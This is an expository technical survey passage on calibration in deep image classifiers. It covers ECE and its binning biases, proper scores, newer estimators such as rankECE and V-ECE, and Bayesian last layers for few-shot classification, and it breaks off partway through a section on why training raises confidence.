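# Calibration of Deep Classifiers and the Effect of Bayesian Weight Uncertainty in Few-Shot Learning

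## Confidence, few-shot classification and uncertainty about weights

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Most are deep neural networks, long chains of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers are called weights, and they output a probability for every class. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the predictions are correct. It matters when someone acts on the probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnostic network that should pass a case to a human doctor when its confidence is low.

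Deep classifiers are often poorly calibrated, and the standard corrections need labelled images held out from training. Few-shot learning leaves almost no images to hold out, because the classifier must learn each new class from one to ten labelled examples. Bayesian methods instead treat the weights as uncertain and combine the predictions of many plausible weight settings, which requires no labels beyond the task's own.

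### From an image to a probability

A deep classifier has two parts. The feature extractor, which is nearly the whole network, turns the pixels of an image into a list of numbers $x$, the features. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, as long as the list of features. Multiplying $w_k$ and $x$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives the logit $z_k = w_k^\top x$, a raw score that may be any positive or negative number. The softmax function converts the logits of all $K$ classes into probabilities:

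$$p(y=k \mid x, W) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $W$ stands for all the last-layer weights. The exponentials make every score positive, and the division makes the scores add up to one. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence, in this case 0.67.

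Doubling the three logits to 4, 2 and 0 does not change the predicted class but raises the confidence to 0.87. Adding the same constant to all three changes neither the class nor the confidence. Confidence therefore depends on the gaps between logits, and a network can predict the right class even when those gaps are far too wide or too narrow.

### What calibration requires

Guo and colleagues write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence, and define perfect calibration as

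$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A classifier is calibrated if, among all predictions made with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct. Of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. The classifier is overconfident at that level if only 65 are right, and underconfident if 95 are. The definition applies to groups of predictions, since a single prediction is either right or wrong and neither outcome refutes a probability of 0.8. Calibration can't be checked exactly on a finite set of images, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share the same value. In practice, one groups predictions of similar confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This average is the expected calibration error (ECE).

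A stricter definition covers all the predicted probabilities, not just the largest. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) call this full calibration in *CalArena*, a benchmark of methods that correct probabilities after training. Suppose a classifier outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for a group of images, and the three classes actually make up 60%, 10% and 30% of that group. Its confidence of 0.6 is right, but the other two probabilities are wrong. Most work on deep networks, including that of Guo and colleagues, measures only the calibration of the largest probability.

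Neither definition guarantees a useful classifier. With five equally common classes, a program that ignores the image and always outputs 0.2 for each class is perfectly calibrated but right only one time in five. Berta and colleagues point out that the easiest way to calibrate any model is to replace every prediction with the class frequencies, but that doing so destroys the model's ability to distinguish the classes. A classifier can also be accurate but poorly calibrated, for example if it is right 80% of the time but its confidence is 0.96.

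### Training and the division of the data

One number that responds to both failings is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as the cross-entropy loss. For $n$ labelled images it is

$$\mathrm{NLL}(W) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i, W).$$

Each image contributes minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to its true class: 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01. A confident mistake therefore adds a lot to the NLL. The program that always outputs 0.2 has an NLL of 1.61 per image. A classifier that is right 80% of the time with confidence 0.8, and whose mistakes fall evenly on the other four classes, averages 0.78. If its confidence rises to 0.96 with the same accuracy, and the remaining 0.04 is split evenly, the average worsens to 0.95. Guo and colleagues recall the standard result that the expected NLL reaches its minimum only when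 the model's probabilities equal the true ones.

That result concerns all the images the classifier might meet, but training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the NLL on a finite sample. Once the true class has the largest logit for every training image, multiplying all last-layer weights by a number above one widens the gaps between logits and lowers the training NLL further, however large the weights already are. Weight decay restrains this growth by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$, whose strength $\lambda$ somebody has to choose. Larger weights then reduce the total loss only if they lower the NLL by more than they raise the penalty.

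Practitioners make such choices by dividing their labelled data into three sets. They fit the weights on training images, compare settings such as $\lambda$ on validation images, and evaluate the finished classifier on test images, which they use for neither fitting nor comparison. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small colour photographs, Guo and colleagues used 45,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test images. They also used the validation images to fit the single number by which temperature scaling, the calibration method they recommend, divides all logits. Guo and colleagues assume that all three sets come from the same distribution.

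### The few-shot setting

In few-shot classification, a model is first trained on base classes that have many labelled images, then used to classify new classes that have few. An *N*-way *k*-shot task consists of $N$ new classes with $k$ labelled images each, called support images. A classifier built from these is tested on other images of the same classes, called query images.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) describe a typical set-up in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*. The *mini*ImageNet collection has 100 classes with 600 images each, divided into 64 base classes, 16 validation classes and 20 new classes. For each task, they draw 5 of the 20 new classes at random, then $k$ support images and 16 query images per class. A 1-shot task therefore has 5 labelled images for learning and 80 images for testing. They average the results over 600 tasks, because the result of any one task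 depends heavily on which images were drawn. The 16 validation classes contain no images of the classes in the task, so they do not serve the same purpose as validation images in ordinary training.

The simplest method freezes the feature extractor trained on the base classes and trains a new last layer on the support images by minimising the NLL. *Associative Alignment for Few-shot Image Classification* (2019) explains that the extractor is frozen because updating all the weights on so few examples would probably overfit to accidental features of those images. Meta-learning methods instead train the network on many simulated few-shot tasks.

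### Why a few labels leave many weights plausible

The last layer alone has far more weights than a task has labels. *Discriminative k-shot learning using probabilistic models* (Bauer, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) uses an extractor with 256 features, so a 5-way task has 1,280 last-layer weights. In the 1-shot case, there are only five labelled images from which to estimate them.

The feature vectors of five support images span at most five of the 256 dimensions, so for each class there are at least 251 independent directions perpendicular to all of them (231 in a 5-shot task, with its 25 images). Adding a vector in any of these directions to the class's weight vector changes no logit on the support images, so the NLL stays exactly the same. The feature vector of a query image will generally have some component along these directions, so its logits do change. Two weight settings that give identical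 logits on every support image may therefore give quite different probabilities on the same query. Weight decay selects the setting with no component in any of these directions, but the labels provide no evidence for that setting over the others.

Finn, Xu and Levine (2018), in *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, observe that a small dataset can be too ambiguous to determine one accurate classifier, no matter how good the prior knowledge from earlier tasks is. *ST-MAML* (2021) includes an experiment they designed using photographs of celebrities. The positive support images share three attributes, such as smiling, wearing a hat and being young, but the true class depends on only two of them. Three rules, one for each pair of attributes, therefore fit the support images equally well, and a method that returns a single classifier can cover only one of them.

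### Prior, posterior and averaging

Bayesian statistics describes this situation with probability distributions over the weights. The prior $p(W)$ expresses which weight settings are plausible before any support image arrives. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, under which small weights are more plausible than large ones:

$$p(W) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2\right)$$

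The number $\alpha$ sets the width: the smaller it is, the wider the prior. The posterior is the distribution after seeing the support set $\mathcal{D}$. By Bayes' rule it is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, which is the probability that the weights give to the observed labels:

$$p(W \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(W) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, W)$$

The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the single setting at which the posterior is highest. Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the search for it into a familiar problem:

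$$W_{\mathrm{MAP}} = \arg\min_W \left[\mathrm{NLL}(W) + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2\right]$$

This is ordinary training with weight decay of strength $\lambda = \alpha$, so training a last layer this way in effect assumes a Gaussian prior.

Posterior averaging keeps the whole distribution. The probability of class $y$ for a query with features $x^*$ is the mean over all weight settings, each counted according to its posterior probability:

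$$p(y \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x^*, W)\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW$$

The integral rarely has an exact solution, so in practice researchers sample several weight settings from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, and average their softmax outputs. If the three rules in the celebrity experiment were equally probable under the posterior, a smiling face with a hat that is not young would get a probability of about one third of belonging to the class. A single rule would give a probability near zero or one.

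Wilson (2020), in *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning*, notes that the average nearly coincides with the MAP estimate when the posterior has a sharp peak, but can differ from it when many settings of the weights remain plausible. Bauer and colleagues use a single estimate for the base-class weights because hundreds of images per class leave little uncertainty about them. New classes have only a few images each, so their weights are much less certain. A Bayesian last layer is appealing here because it represents uncertainty in the final weights while keeping the feature extractor fixed. *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (Marković, Heins and colleagues, 2026) reports that this requires a small fraction of the computation needed for a posterior over the whole network. However, this approach leaves out uncertainty about the features.

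People use the word "Bayesian" for several changes to a classifier. Wilson considers averaging over weights the defining change, and calls priors without it "simply regularization", meaning a penalty like weight decay. Bauer and colleagues focus mostly on the prior, which they learn from the base-class weights, and predict with a MAP estimate. Marković and colleagues average over weights but also replace the softmax likelihood, so a gain over standard training could come from either change.

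The effects of the prior and the averaging are especially hard to separate in a few-shot task. The likelihood is constant along the 251 directions that leave every support logit unchanged, so with a Gaussian prior of the kind above, the posterior along them equals the prior. For a 1-shot classifier, most of the spread in the posterior therefore comes from the chosen width of the prior, and we cannot tell from five labels whether that width was right. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, builds a method for large networks on the same split between directions that change a model's outputs on the data and directions that do not.

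The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats methods that represent uncertainty and methods that correct probabilities after training as complementary. With thousands of validation images, one can use both. A 1-shot task has no second image of any class to set aside, and Bauer and colleagues note that cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data to tune a setting, cannot be applied there. This raises the question of whether uncertainty about the weights can correct the probabilities without held-out labels and, if so, whether the improvement comes from averaging over weights, from the prior or from a changed likelihood.

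## How calibration is measured

Every measure of calibration has to combine predictions whose confidences are similar but not identical. The method of combining them matters little with 10,000 test images, but it matters a lot with the 75 query images of a typical few-shot task.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A reliability diagram divides the confidence range from 0 to 1 into $M$ bins of equal width and groups test predictions by the bin that contains their confidence. For the set $B_m$ of predictions in bin $m$, Guo and colleagues compute the accuracy $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$, which is the share that are correct, and the mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$. The diagram has one bar per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy as the height. The bars of a calibrated classifier follow the diagonal. Bars below it indicate overconfidence, and bars above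 it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a large gap between a bar and the diagonal may come from five images or five thousand. Guo and colleagues print a histogram of the confidences above their diagrams.

Two numbers summarise the gaps. The ECE weights each gap by $|B_m|/n$, the share of all $n$ predictions that fall in its bin, and the maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest single gap:

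$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|, \qquad \mathrm{MCE} = \max_m \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose 100 predictions fall into three of ten bins as follows.

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
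| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | −0.05 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.08, and the MCE is 0.11. Over all 100 predictions, the mean confidence is 0.81 and the accuracy is 0.75, a gap of 0.06. This gap is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the last bin offsets part of the overconfidence in the other two, whereas the ECE adds up absolute values. The ECE therefore does not show the direction of the error, and would still be 0.08 if every gap had the opposite sign.

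Guo and colleagues suggest the MCE for high-risk applications, where the worst case matters most. However, the MCE depends on a single bin, which may contain very few images.

### What ECE leaves out

Errors can still cancel within a bin. If one wide bin held the last two groups of the example, its 50 predictions would have a mean confidence of 0.67 and an accuracy of 0.66. The gap in that bin would be 0.01, and the ECE would fall from 0.08 to 0.06 although no prediction had changed. Merging bins can never raise the ECE or the MCE. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) reports that the MCE of the same uncorrected CIFAR-10 networks is 44% with 10 bins, 55% with 100 and 65% with 500. An ECE or MCE therefore means little to a reader who doesn't know the number of bins.

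Equal-width bins also fill unevenly. Deep networks often give most images a confidence near 1, so the top bin holds most of the predictions and each of the others holds only a handful. Adaptive or equal-mass bins avoid this by placing the boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions, but the boundaries then differ between classifiers.

The choice of bins can change which method looks best. *Bayesian Exploration of Pre-trained Models for Low-shot Image Classification* (2024) compares four ways of combining pretrained models on ImageNet. The proposed method has a slightly worse ECE than one rival but the best thresholded adaptive calibration error (TACE), which uses equal-mass bins for every class and leaves out very small probabilities. The reliability diagrams also show that the proposed method tends to be underconfident and the rival overconfident, which neither ECE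 nor TACE would reveal.

ECE also depends only on the probability of the predicted class. Classwise ECE repeats the calculation for each of the $K$ classes, comparing the probability of class $k$ with how often class $k$ actually occurs, and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{classwise\ ECE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{m,k}|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{freq}_k(B_{m,k}) - \mathrm{conf}_k(B_{m,k})\bigr|$$

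Here $B_{m,k}$ contains the images whose predicted probability for class $k$ lies in bin $m$, $\mathrm{freq}_k$ is the share of them that belong to class $k$, and $\mathrm{conf}_k$ is their mean predicted probability for class $k$. A classifier that outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 where the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 has an ECE of zero but a classwise ECE of (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.13. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes a correction for test images that differ from the training images. It reports classwise errors as well as the usual ones to check that the correction also improves the probabilities of classes other than the predicted one.

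With hundreds of classes, nearly all the probabilities in this average and their gaps are close to zero, so a small classwise ECE is unremarkable. Classwise ECE also checks each class separately. Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations* that full calibration is stricter because it conditions on the entire list of probabilities.

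Predictions can have a low ECE without being informative. If the classifier in the example gave all 100 images a confidence of 0.75, its ECE would be zero, but the confidence would no longer separate the group that is right 84% of the time from the group that is right 60%. *JUCAL* (2026) warns that one can lower ECE in this way without making a model more useful, but adds that a very high ECE still indicates a real problem.

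### The Brier score and the negative log-likelihood

Proper scores respond to both calibration and informativeness. A score is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected value by stating the true probabilities. The NLL has this property, and so does the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities $p$ and a list $e_Y$ that has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - e_Y \rVert^2$$

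The multiclass Brier score ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better. In a 5-way task, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 0.2 scores 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.8.

Let $q$ be the true class frequencies among images that receive the prediction $p$. The Brier score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - e_Y \rVert^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - q \rVert^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\bigl[1 - \lVert q \rVert^2\bigr]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

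The calibration part is zero when the stated probabilities equal the true frequencies. The refinement part is the score that would remain if the probabilities were corrected perfectly. It is small when the predictions sort the images into groups that each contain almost only one class. The NLL splits the same way. Its calibration part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $p$ to $q$, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, and its refinement part is the entropy of $q$, which measures how unpredictable the class remains.

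The 100 predictions above illustrate the split. The Brier score here is the mean squared difference between each prediction's confidence and its outcome, which is 1 if the prediction was correct and 0 if it was not. All predictions in a group share the group's mean confidence.

| | ECE | Brier score (calibration + refinement) | NLL (calibration + refinement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.08 | 0.1855 (0.0073 + 0.1782) | 0.582 (0.044 + 0.538) |
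| 0.75 for every image | 0 | 0.1875 (0 + 0.1875) | 0.562 (0 + 0.562) |

The original confidences have the better Brier score, because distinguishing the three groups improves the score more than miscalibration worsens it. The constant has the better NLL. Each of the eight mistakes at confidence 0.95 contributes 3.0 to the NLL, compared with 1.4 for a mistake at 0.75, so the NLL penalises overconfidence more heavily than the Brier score does. The true probabilities are best under any proper score, but two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect classifiers differently.

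In this example, refinement makes up 96% of the Brier score. A method may therefore have a lower Brier score or NLL only because it is more accurate. Attributing the gain to calibration requires estimating the calibration part separately, which is as hard as estimating the ECE because $q$ is unknown.

*Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* (2020) contains two examples of why ECE alone is not enough to judge a classifier. One experiment compares likelihood formulas on Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species, using 1 to 30 training examples per class and 200 random splits of the data. A Gaussian likelihood had the lowest ECE up to 15 examples per class, but the paper's proposed likelihood did well on accuracy and Brier score at all sizes. Another experiment adds strong noise to the images in 5-way tasks. On noisy photographs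 of birds, RelationNet, a few-shot method that learns to compare pairs of images, had an accuracy of 20.0% and a Brier score of 0.800. A classifier that assigns a probability of 0.2 to every class would have the same accuracy and Brier score, but its ECE would be zero.

### Why small samples inflate ECE

Even a perfectly calibrated classifier usually has a positive ECE on a finite test set. Suppose a bin contains five images, all at confidence 0.8, and each prediction has an 80% chance of being correct. The gap between accuracy and confidence is zero only if exactly four predictions are correct, which has probability 0.41. The gap is 0.2 if all five are correct (probability 0.33) or only three are (probability 0.20). Averaged over all possible outcomes, the gap is 0.13. This expected gap falls to about 0.045 with 50 images and 0.014 with 500.

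The gap in a bin is an absolute value, so chance deviations in different bins add up instead of cancelling. These deviations also tend to be smaller at high confidence. For five images, the expected gap of a calibrated classifier is 0.19 at confidence 0.5 but 0.08 at confidence 0.95. On small samples, a more accurate and confident classifier will therefore tend to have a lower ECE than a less accurate one, even when both are perfectly calibrated. For the same reason, ECE will tend to be lower on 5-shot tasks than on 1-shot tasks.

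More bins reduce the cancellation of real errors but leave fewer images in each, which increases this bias. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, quantify the second effect for predictions with two possible outcomes, using squared gaps in place of absolute ones. They prove that the expected value of the binned estimate differs from the true binned value by at most $K/n$, where $K$ is now the number of bins and $n$ the number of predictions. They also show that the bias can really be of this order. For a perfectly calibrated model whose predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1, the estimate averages

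$$\frac{K}{6n}\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^{n}\right)$$

With 15 bins and 75 predictions, this is 0.033, the square of 0.18. Chatterjee and Barber cite a recommendation to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of $n$. If the constant of proportionality were one, that would give about four bins for 75 predictions and 22 for 10,000.

One can also measure the bias directly. Jürgens and colleagues describe consistency resampling, a test that keeps the predicted probabilities and replaces the true labels with random ones drawn from those probabilities. The classifier is perfectly calibrated for the new labels, so its ECE on them is due to chance alone. Repeating the draw many times shows which ECE values a calibrated classifier with the same confidences would produce. An observed ECE is evidence of miscalibration only if it is clearly above these values.

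### One task at a time or all tasks together

A 5-way task with 15 query images per class provides 75 predictions. With 15 bins, the three lowest stay empty because the largest of five probabilities can't be below 0.2, so the other twelve hold about six predictions each on average. If the confidences of a perfectly calibrated classifier were spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, its ECE on one such task would average about 0.13. Computing ECE on thousands of tasks and taking the mean estimates this average more precisely but does not reduce it.

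The alternative is to pool the predictions from all tasks before binning them. Three thousand tasks provide 225,000 predictions, and the same classifier would then have an ECE of roughly 0.002, assuming the predictions are independent. The two procedures can thus give ECEs that differ by a factor of more than 50 for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

Pooled and per-task ECE also measure different things. Suppose a classifier has a confidence of 0.7 on every image, and its accuracy is 0.6 in half of the tasks and 0.8 in the other half. Its pooled ECE is zero because 70% of all predictions are correct, but its confidence is off by 0.1 in every task. Pooled ECE measures whether confidence matches accuracy over many tasks, while somebody with five new classes wants to know whether it matches for those five. One could measure this by comparing mean confidence with accuracy within each task, without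 bins. In this example, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.04, well below the actual gap of 0.1.

Few-shot papers differ in which procedure they follow. *Bayesian Evidential Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (Linghu, Lou et al., 2022) describes averaging the ECE over all test tasks, but some of its values look too small for that. It reports an ECE of 0.11% for a classifier that is right on 48% of *mini*ImageNet query images in 1-shot tasks. With 75 or 80 query images per task, a perfectly calibrated classifier with that accuracy would average an ECE of roughly 3 to 5%, even with a single bin. Pooling the predictions from all tasks would explain the reported value much better.

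*Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes* computes ECE, MCE and Brier scores on 3,000 random tasks. It shows one reliability diagram per method, which suggests that it pools predictions across tasks. *Accelerating Convergence in Bayesian Few-Shot Classification* (2024) also uses 3,000 tasks and presents its results the same way. Bauer and colleagues use 600 tasks with 15 query images per class, 45,000 predictions in total, and also draw one calibration curve per method.

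Calibration is also measured on tasks other than *mini*ImageNet. *BayesAdapter* (2024), which presents a method for adapting a large pretrained model, reports a separate ECE for each of eleven datasets and each number of labelled images per class.

The number of bins also varies. *Gaussian Process Meta Few-shot Classifier Learning via Linear Discriminant Laplace Approximation* (2021) gives 20 as an example, while the Iris experiment used 10. The 2021 paper also tunes a temperature on 3,000 tasks drawn from the test classes before measuring the ECE on another 3,000. Its classifier has therefore benefited from many labels of the new classes, so its ECE is not comparable with that of a classifier that has seen only its support images. For these reasons, ECE values from different few-shot papers should not be ranked together. Comparisons within a paper are safer if the methods have similar accuracy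 or the predictions are pooled.

### Estimators without fixed bins

Several newer measures avoid fixed bins. Most are defined for binary outcomes, but they also apply to a multiclass classifier's confidence if the outcome is whether the prediction was correct. Let $p_i$ be the confidence of prediction $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and let $q_i$ be the true accuracy at that confidence.

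No estimator of calibration error is reliable in every situation. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem to this effect for the squared calibration error, the mean of $(q-p)^2$. For example, a model's confidences might all lie very close to some value $c$ without ever repeating exactly. In one case, each prediction is correct with probability $c$, and the calibration error is zero. In another, the outcome is a fixed function of the confidence that jumps between 0 and 1 so rapidly that the sample looks just as random, and the squared error is about $c(1-c)$. An estimator computed only from the sample has the same average value in both cases, so in at least one of them that average is wrong by $c(1-c)/2$ or more. For $c = 0.5$ that is 0.125, regardless of the sample size.

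This rules out a uniformly consistent estimator, which would have a guaranteed accuracy for all distributions. For one fixed classifier and distribution, estimates can still converge to the true value as the sample grows, but there is no way to know how large a sample is enough without assuming that the classifier's accuracy changes fairly smoothly with confidence.

The smooth calibration error builds in such an assumption. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, define its value on a sample as

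$$\max_{w}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(p_i)\,(r_i - p_i)$$

where the weight $w$ must stay between −1 and 1 and may not change by more than the confidence does. If $w$ could take any values between −1 and 1, its best choice over the whole population would be +1 wherever the classifier is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and the result would be the exact ECE. The smooth version only allows gradual transitions. In the example with 100 predictions, the best weights are −1 for the two overconfident groups and −0.8 for the underconfident one, since their confidences are only 0.2 apart. The smooth calibration error is therefore 0.062 instead of 0.08.

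Tiny changes in the predictions have only tiny effects on the smooth calibration error, but they can change ECE a lot. Suppose a classifier gives every image a confidence of 0.5 and is right half of the time, so its ECE is zero. If its confidence drops to 0.499 for the images it gets right and rises to 0.501 for the others, the exact ECE jumps to 0.501. The binned ECE also jumps with ten bins, because 0.5 is a boundary, but stays at zero with 15 bins, because both values fall into the same bin. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.0005.

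Computing it requires solving a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Futami and Nitanda cite a proof that the value on a test sample of $n$ predictions differs from the population value by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. This guarantee is useful for thousands of pooled predictions, but a single few-shot task with 75 predictions is still too small, because $1/\sqrt{75}$ is about 0.12.

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate the original ECE, without restricting the weights to gradual changes. They point out that binned ECE picks the sign for each bin from the same outcomes on which it then measures the gap. Chance deviations therefore always count as miscalibration. V-ECE separates the two steps by cross-validation:

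1. Divide the test predictions into five parts.
2. On four parts, fit a recalibration function $\hat{g}$ that predicts the outcome from the classifier's probabilities.
3. On the remaining part, average $w_i(r_i - p_i)$, where $w_i$ is +1 if $\hat{g}$ gives a higher probability than $p_i$ and −1 if it gives a lower one.
4. Repeat this for each part and average the five results.

A wrong sign can only lower the expected result, so the estimate is on average no larger than the true calibration error. If $\hat{g}$ wrongly treated the last group in the example as overconfident, the estimate would be 0.055 + 0.015 − 0.01 = 0.06 instead of 0.08. The estimate depends only on the direction of the correction. The method also divides the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, which are 0.07 and 0.01 in the example. With more than two classes, $\hat{g}$ can use the entire list of probabilities,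 so V-ECE can also estimate violations of full calibration.

To test V-ECE on classifiers whose true calibration error was known, Berta and colleagues took the predictions of real classifiers on tabular data, fitted a separate model to the relation between predictions and labels, and drew new labels from that model. For 176 two-class classifiers, most estimators that fit and measure on the same data overestimated the error in 69 to 98% of cases, while V-ECE and its variants did so in 13 to 34%. V-ECE recovered 84% of the true absolute error in the median case. It was significantly more accurate than equal-width bins and about as accurate as 15 equal-mass bins. On 168 classifiers with 3 to 26 classes, V-ECE was the most accurate estimator, although it typically recovered only about 72% of the absolute error and 30% of the squared error.

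These test sets had between 915 and 10,177 predictions. With only 75 predictions, 60 would be available to fit $\hat{g}$, and many signs would be wrong. The estimate would then be too low, whereas binned ECE is too high.

Chatterjee and Barber's rankECE, from September 2026, needs neither bins nor a fitted function. It sorts the predictions by confidence and multiplies the errors of neighbours:

$$\mathrm{rankECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (r_i - p_i)(r_{i+1} - p_{i+1}), \qquad p_1 \le p_2 \le \dots \le p_n$$

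If the classifier is calibrated, the errors of two neighbouring predictions are independent and average zero, so their product also averages zero. If the accuracy around some confidence is 0.11 too low, both errors average −0.11 and their product averages 0.0121. The average product therefore estimates the squared calibration error, which is 0.0073 in the example with 100 predictions.

The expected value of rankECE never exceeds the true squared error and falls below it by at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the gap $q-p$ rises and falls between confidence 0 and 1. RankECE improves most on binning when the gap changes sign many times. Chatterjee and Barber construct a case in which the gap alternates between $+c$ and $-c$ over $m$ cycles. With $K$ bins, where $K$ is much smaller than $m$, the errors cancel within each bin and the binned value is at most $c^2K/m$. RankECE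 stays close to the true value of $c^2$ as long as $n$ is much larger than $m$.

They also tested four pretrained language models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, on samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews. For all four models, RankECE was closer to the reference value than binned estimates were. Bins averaging 20 reviews each gave values that were too high at every sample size. The reference value was itself a binned estimate, corrected for bias and computed on 50,000 reviews.

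RankECE removes most of the bias but not the random variation. For a calibrated classifier whose confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, Chatterjee and Barber's formula gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 with 75 predictions. A classifier that is overconfident by 0.1 everywhere has a squared error of 0.01, which is too small to detect from one task. With 225,000 pooled predictions, the standard deviation is about 0.0004, and the same error would be easy to detect. But neighbours in the pooled list mostly come from different tasks, so errors that are positive in some tasks and negative in others cancel here too.

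## Which networks are miscalibrated, and why

Much of the work on calibrating deep networks goes back to a 2017 study in which Guo and colleagues compared two convolutional networks trained on the 100 image classes of CIFAR-100. One was LeNet, a 5-layer design from 1998. The other was a 110-layer ResNet, a 2016 design with shortcuts that carry values past some layers. LeNet's mean confidence roughly matched its accuracy of 55%. The ResNet classified 72% of the test images correctly, but its mean confidence was about 89%, assuming it was overconfident in every confidence bin.

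| Network | Dataset | Test error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 44.92% | 4.85% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 27.83% | 16.53% |
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-10 | 15.57% | 3.02% |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 6.21% | 4.60% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 22.31% | 5.48% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | House numbers (SVHN) | 1.98% | 0.44% |

The result surprised Guo and colleagues because a 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically give well-calibrated probabilities on two-class problems. Guo and colleagues concluded that modern networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, are poorly calibrated. However, the degree of miscalibration depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet's ECE is only 1.6 percentage points higher than LeNet's. On house numbers, the ResNet's ECE is below 1%, but a classifier that is right 98% of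 the time can't be overconfident by more than 2 points on average.

### Depth, width, batch normalisation and weight decay

LeNet and the ResNet differ in many ways, so Guo and colleagues ran four further experiments that each varied one setting.

| Setting varied | Network | Classification error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | Lower in deeper networks | Much higher in deeper networks |
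| Filters per layer | ResNet with 14 layers | Lower in wider networks | Much higher in wider networks |
| Batch normalisation | Convolutional network with 6 layers | Slightly lower with it | Higher with it |
| Weight decay | ResNet with 110 layers | Lowest at a moderate strength | Continues to fall at greater strengths |

Even the smallest networks in the first two experiments were somewhat miscalibrated. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training to keep their distribution stable, worsened calibration at both high and low learning rates (the size of the training steps). The network in the weight decay experiment also used batch normalisation, along with data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Its ECE kept falling as weight decay increased well beyond the strength that gave the best accuracy. It rose slightly only at the strongest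 settings, perhaps because so much decay interfered with training. Choosing weight decay by validation accuracy therefore tends to give too little for good calibration.

By 2017, these settings had all changed in the direction associated with worse calibration. Networks were deeper and wider, batch normalisation was common, and the best ImageNet models of 2015 used a tenth of the weight decay of earlier ones. Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that these changes cause miscalibration. For example, changing a network's depth also changes how closely it fits its training images, and that fit may be what affects calibration.

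### Why confidence keeps rising during training

The explanation that Guo and colleagues propose starts from the training loss. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which studies side effects of cheaper training methods, writes the confidence $c$ in terms of margins. The margin $\Delta_j$ is the logit of the predicted class minus the logit of another class $j$:

$$c = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j} e^{-\Delta_j}}$$

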